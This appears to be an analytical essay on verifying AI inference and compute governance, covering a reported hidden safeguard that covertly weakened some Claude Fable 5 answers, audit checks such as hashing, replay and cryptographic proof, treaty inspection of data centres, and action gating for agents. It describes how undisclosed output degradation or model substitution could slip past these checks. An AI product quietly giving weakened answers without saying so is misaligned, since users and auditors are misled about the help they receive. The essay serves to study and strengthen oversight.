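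Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers protested within hours, including former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually side with the company. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Its apps now pass requests that trigger the safeguard to the latest Claude Opus model and tell the user. Developers who use Fable through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

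Anthropic had already published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that, under this document, Claude should help as well as it can or be open about falling short. The hidden safeguard pushed the served product toward falling short without saying so, although Anthropic had changed neither the constitution nor the training.

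### Which checks would have revealed the change

If Anthropic had weakened the same answers without disclosing it, a hash of the weight files would still have matched, because none of the three methods alters those files. Fable also has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gives to selected partners, so a hash of the weights cannot distinguish the two products.

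An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights could have replayed a sample of requests under the declared specification. If 0.03% of traffic was affected, a random sample of 3,200 requests would have about a 62% chance of including an affected one, and the auditor would need about 10,000 for a 95% chance. An auditor who chose requests about training pipelines or AI chips would need far fewer. The check would also have to be sensitive enough to detect a single weakened reply.

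| Check | Would it have revealed an undisclosed change? |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weight files | No |
| Replay by an auditor with the weights | Yes, if the sample included affected requests and the check was sensitive enough |
| Cryptographic proof, as in FlashProve | Yes for steering or extra weights outside the commitment, but for a changed prompt only if the customer could see the whole prompt |
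| Attestation | Only if somebody inspected the software behind the approved measurements and found the classifier |
| Statistical tests of replies | Probably not, because so few replies changed and outsiders had no trusted copy to compare them with |
| Ordinary benchmarks | Only if their tasks triggered the classifier |

A researcher who received a poor answer would have learned little from it, since models also give poor answers for ordinary reasons.

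Replay and proof compare the run with a declared specification. If Anthropic had declared the safeguard to the auditor as part of that specification, a replay would have reproduced the weakened answers and passed, but someone would still have had to decide whether the weakening was acceptable.

Nobody needed a technical check in this case. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard, a reader found the paragraph, and Anthropic changed the policy within two days under public pressure. This counts against the claim that governance needs verification, but the outcome depended on Anthropic's decision to publish. Forethought warns that a company could apply a hidden change to supporters of one political party, or to a single person, and withdraw it quickly. Outsiders would find such a change very hard to detect.

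### Whether the tested system has to be the one in service

The Fable case supports the premise that a rule binds a particular system, if "system" means more than the model. The constitution described the model's behaviour, but the safeguard acted on the product around it. Forethought proposes that companies either apply their published standards equally to every deployment or write a separate "system spec" for the whole product. Some rules don't bind an AI system. A duty to publish test results binds a company, and a ban on unapproved bank transfers binds whoever makes the transfer.

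Anthropic's results show why evaluators should test the product that customers use. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Mythos scored 88.0 and Fable 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards hand some work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which lowers some scores. An evaluator who tested only Mythos would have overestimated Fable by 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench, but by only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

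A test of one system can still set an upper limit on what another can do, so the premise that results apply only to the system tested is too strict. Anthropic ran many of its tests on biological and chemical weapons with an earlier version of the model, with the safeguards against harmful requests removed, to find out what the model could do if it didn't refuse. If that version can't help someone build a weapon, the product with safeguards presumably can't either.

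This reasoning depends on the two versions having similar abilities. Anthropic expected them to be broadly similar but did not compare them directly. Evaluators therefore need evidence that the property they measured also holds for the served system, though not always proof that the tested and served systems are identical.

### Rules whose breach shows in the output

It is hard to dispute that compliance must be knowable, but people can often learn about a breach without verifying the computation, depending on where the breach is visible.

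| Rule | Where a breach shows | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never print another customer's account number | In a single reply | The reply and a list of account numbers |
| Give all customers the same advice, whatever their politics | Across many replies | Replies to customers who differ only in their politics |
| Never secretly weaken an answer | Usually not in the reply | A trusted copy of the model, a record of the full computation, or an insider |
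| Serve only a model that has passed a safety test | Usually not in the reply | Evidence that links the served model to the tested one |
| Train no model above a size limit without declaring it | Not in the outputs of any declared model | An account of what all the relevant chips did |

The ban on printing account numbers doesn't require a regulator to verify which model wrote the reply. A simple filter can enforce the rule, and a customer who receives somebody else's number can complain.

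The rule about equal advice takes more work to check, because no single reply proves a breach. A tester can send the same question with different descriptions of the customer and compare the answers. This works only if the host doesn't recognise the test, and if it treats real customers the same way as the invented ones.

Testing outputs is not enough to check compliance with the last three rules in the table. An untested model may give good mortgage advice, and an undeclared training run may never produce a public reply. The precondition argument is strong for these rules, though the evidence can come from inspectors or employees instead of a cryptographic check.

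### Identical output on all hardware

A stronger thesis holds that identical output on all hardware is both necessary and sufficient for trustworthy AI.

Alves and colleagues argue that without exact repeatability, the parties to a dispute could no longer settle it by testing whether two results are equal and would have to rely on probable agreement. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which studies AI systems that look up stored documents offline, also treats exact repeatability as a condition for exact verification. None of the software measured for that paper met this condition. For example, full-precision results from ONNX Runtime, a common program, changed between processor designs.

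This shows that exact checks need exact repeatability, but not that trust needs exact checks or that results must match on all hardware. Alves and colleagues list the GPU's design among the inputs that determine a result, along with the model, prompt, seed and decoding settings, so their service can settle disputes between machines with GPUs of the same design.

Other checks, such as Token-DiFR and FlashProve, don't require the verifier to reproduce the host's bits, so identical output on all hardware isn't necessary.

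Supporters of exact checks are right, however, that a tolerance can be too loose. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that AI agents commit to one of three levels of repeatability: full, statistical or none. At the statistical level, a replay must reach a minimum score for character-level similarity to the original. The paper sets this minimum at 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose, because honest runs often give the same answer in different words. Outputs from different companies' models scored 0.114 on average, slightly above the minimum for prose, so a substituted model could often pass. The paper mistakenly describes this average as well below the minimum.

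The claim that identical output is sufficient is even weaker. Suppose the bank's assistant recommends the partner's insurance to every customer over 70, and its output is bit-for-bit identical on every machine. Every replay would match. Replays could also match with a hidden safeguard like Fable's, if its classifier and steering gave the same result each time.

Identical output doesn't even show that the machines are running the intended model correctly. Karim ran an integer version of GLM-4.5-Air, and its hashes matched across machines. But he did not compare its full answer with the original model's, because no machine in the test held the original at full precision.

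### Agreements between states

Verification matters most where states fear that a rival will cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares these states' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties fail to cooperate although both would gain from it. A state that limits its own AI while a rival secretly does not may be worse off than with no agreement. If each state can detect the other's cheating, both may be willing to sign.

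Checking declared computations is only part of a treaty inspector's work. Baker and colleagues add two tasks that neither replay nor cryptographic proof can perform. The inspector also has to establish that:

- known data centres did no undeclared large-scale AI work;
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

An inspector can look for undeclared work in a known data centre by comparing the declared jobs with an estimate of what the chips did, based for example on their power use. If the power readings suggest that 10,000 chips were busy all month but the declared jobs needed only 7,000, the operator has to explain what the other 3,000 were doing.

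Baker and colleagues build this accounting around AI chips because other resources are harder to track. Electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little physical space.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 95% chance of exposing a false declaration but a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build the data centre. The scheme then has only about a 20% chance of catching the state, and better replay would not raise that chance.

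Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check both declared and undeclared work. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using the methods that rely on people with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

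The scheme covers only work that would use thousands of advanced chips for months. This spares small users from inspection, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use. They also distinguish checking compliance with a technical rule from choosing a good rule. An inspector might prove that a training run stayed below a limit on computation even if the limit does little to prevent harm.

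### What could be ready within years

Harack and colleagues assess which agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
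| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They base these judgments on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, and that militaries will use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. But the forecast depends on governments paying for the equipment and letting inspectors into data centres. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, most AI computation will remain unverifiable.

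The timetable also depends on the hardware. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to design, produce and install in large numbers, but separate devices on the network might take only several months of focused work. With either approach, Harack and colleagues want states to jointly build and guard a neutral data centre where software could test one side's secret data without revealing it to the other.

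Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds on the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, in which devices hash a data centre's traffic and the verifier challenges records later. The draft keeps the secret data inside the inspected state's own data centre and doesn't require the two states to trust any chip in common:

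1. Optical fibre splitters send the hashes to both states. The prover recomputes them to make sure that the hashing devices are not leaking anything else.
2. When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the prover enters the matching data into a sealed auditing environment.
3. At least three computers there replay the work and check it against the rules. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
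4. A verdict leaves the environment only if all the computers agree.

Both states have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as the glass splitters, and guards and cameras protect the equipment. The replay still needs fast AI chips, which might be compromised. Each computer in the auditing environment therefore gives its chips the inputs but not the prover's claimed result, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

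Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. An identity check would pass, so software has to assess the content of the exchanges. The prover keeps the records, so inspectors can screen old exchanges again with better software, and a cheat would have to guess what that software might detect.

The system doesn't have to catch every violation to deter a state that wants to stay undetected. The chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, only has to exceed the expected gain from cheating. If the loss would be ten times the gain, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

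Deterrence weakens if a state can blame every mismatch on a technical fault, but an agreement would soon collapse if the other side treated every fault as cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the computers involved, or partial penalties. Cankaya leaves the political side of such investigations open and asks engineers how far it's possible to account for all the traffic that leaves a server. Nobody has yet tested the whole design against determined attackers.

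### Rules that work without checking the model

Liability can discourage some harms without any check on the computation. If the assistant tells a customer that a loan costs $1,199.10 a month when it costs $1,919.10, the customer can show a court the reply and the loss. A law could make the bank pay whether the cause was a bad model, a changed prompt or a faulty chip. The bank would then have a reason to check its host, even if the regulator never did.

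Liability works less well when victims don't know that anything happened. A researcher who unknowingly received a weakened answer from Fable would have had no reason to sue. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe that costs more than the company could pay.

A duty to disclose can reveal hidden practices, as Anthropic's voluntary disclosure did. Forethought wants companies to announce such interventions prominently rather than in an unfamiliar part of a long document. A company willing to lie can still publish a false statement, so a disclosure duty needs some chance that a lie will be exposed.

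Employees may provide that chance. Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use hidden interventions that degrade or alter answers, which would give employees a clear reason to report a breach. It considers this protection rather weak and expects outside verification to follow. A few engineers might be able to change a prompt for one group of customers, whereas a large secret training run probably needs many people, any of whom might talk.

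### Checking actions instead of models

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes leaving an AI agent free to plan but giving it no power to carry out certain high-risk actions. The idea comes from institutions that already control powerful people this way. For example, a doctor may reason freely about a patient but needs a valid licence to prescribe a controlled drug.

Suppose the bank's assistant is about to send $200,000 to a house seller. It first declares the transfer to a control program, which returns a random identifier and a list of required evidence. The assistant then collects signed statements from separate sources, perhaps a land registry confirming who owns the house and an identity service confirming who the customer is. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the assistant can't reuse it for another transfer. The control program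 checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule and makes the payment only if every condition holds.

The bank can enforce this rule without knowing which model requested the transfer, because substituting the model or changing its prompt doesn't make it possible to forge the land registry's signature. This is strong evidence that some rules about AI don't need a verified model. The bank still needs verification, though, because it relies on a gate that checks requests using facts about the house and the customer as the references.

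The method covers only actions that somebody has classified as high-risk, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from giving biased advice about insurance. A signed statement may also be false, or become outdated before the payment goes through. Salfeld-Nebgen adds that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate. Collecting several statements also takes time, so the method suits house purchases better than routine card payments.

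### A treaty without verification

States have sometimes signed treaties they couldn't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but doesn't provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union helped create the treaty, then secretly broke it by running a large weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992. Negotiators later tried to add a verification system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

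The convention has still done some good. Nearly every state has joined it, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its programme in 1969, so its decision did not depend on inspecting anyone else. An unverified treaty can thus strengthen a norm among states willing to follow it, but this one did not stop a major power that saw an advantage in cheating.

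Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. A limit on frontier AI would probably need similar checks if each side expected a secret lead to bring a large military or economic advantage. A promise to share research on AI accidents could work without such checks, because a state that broke it would gain much less.
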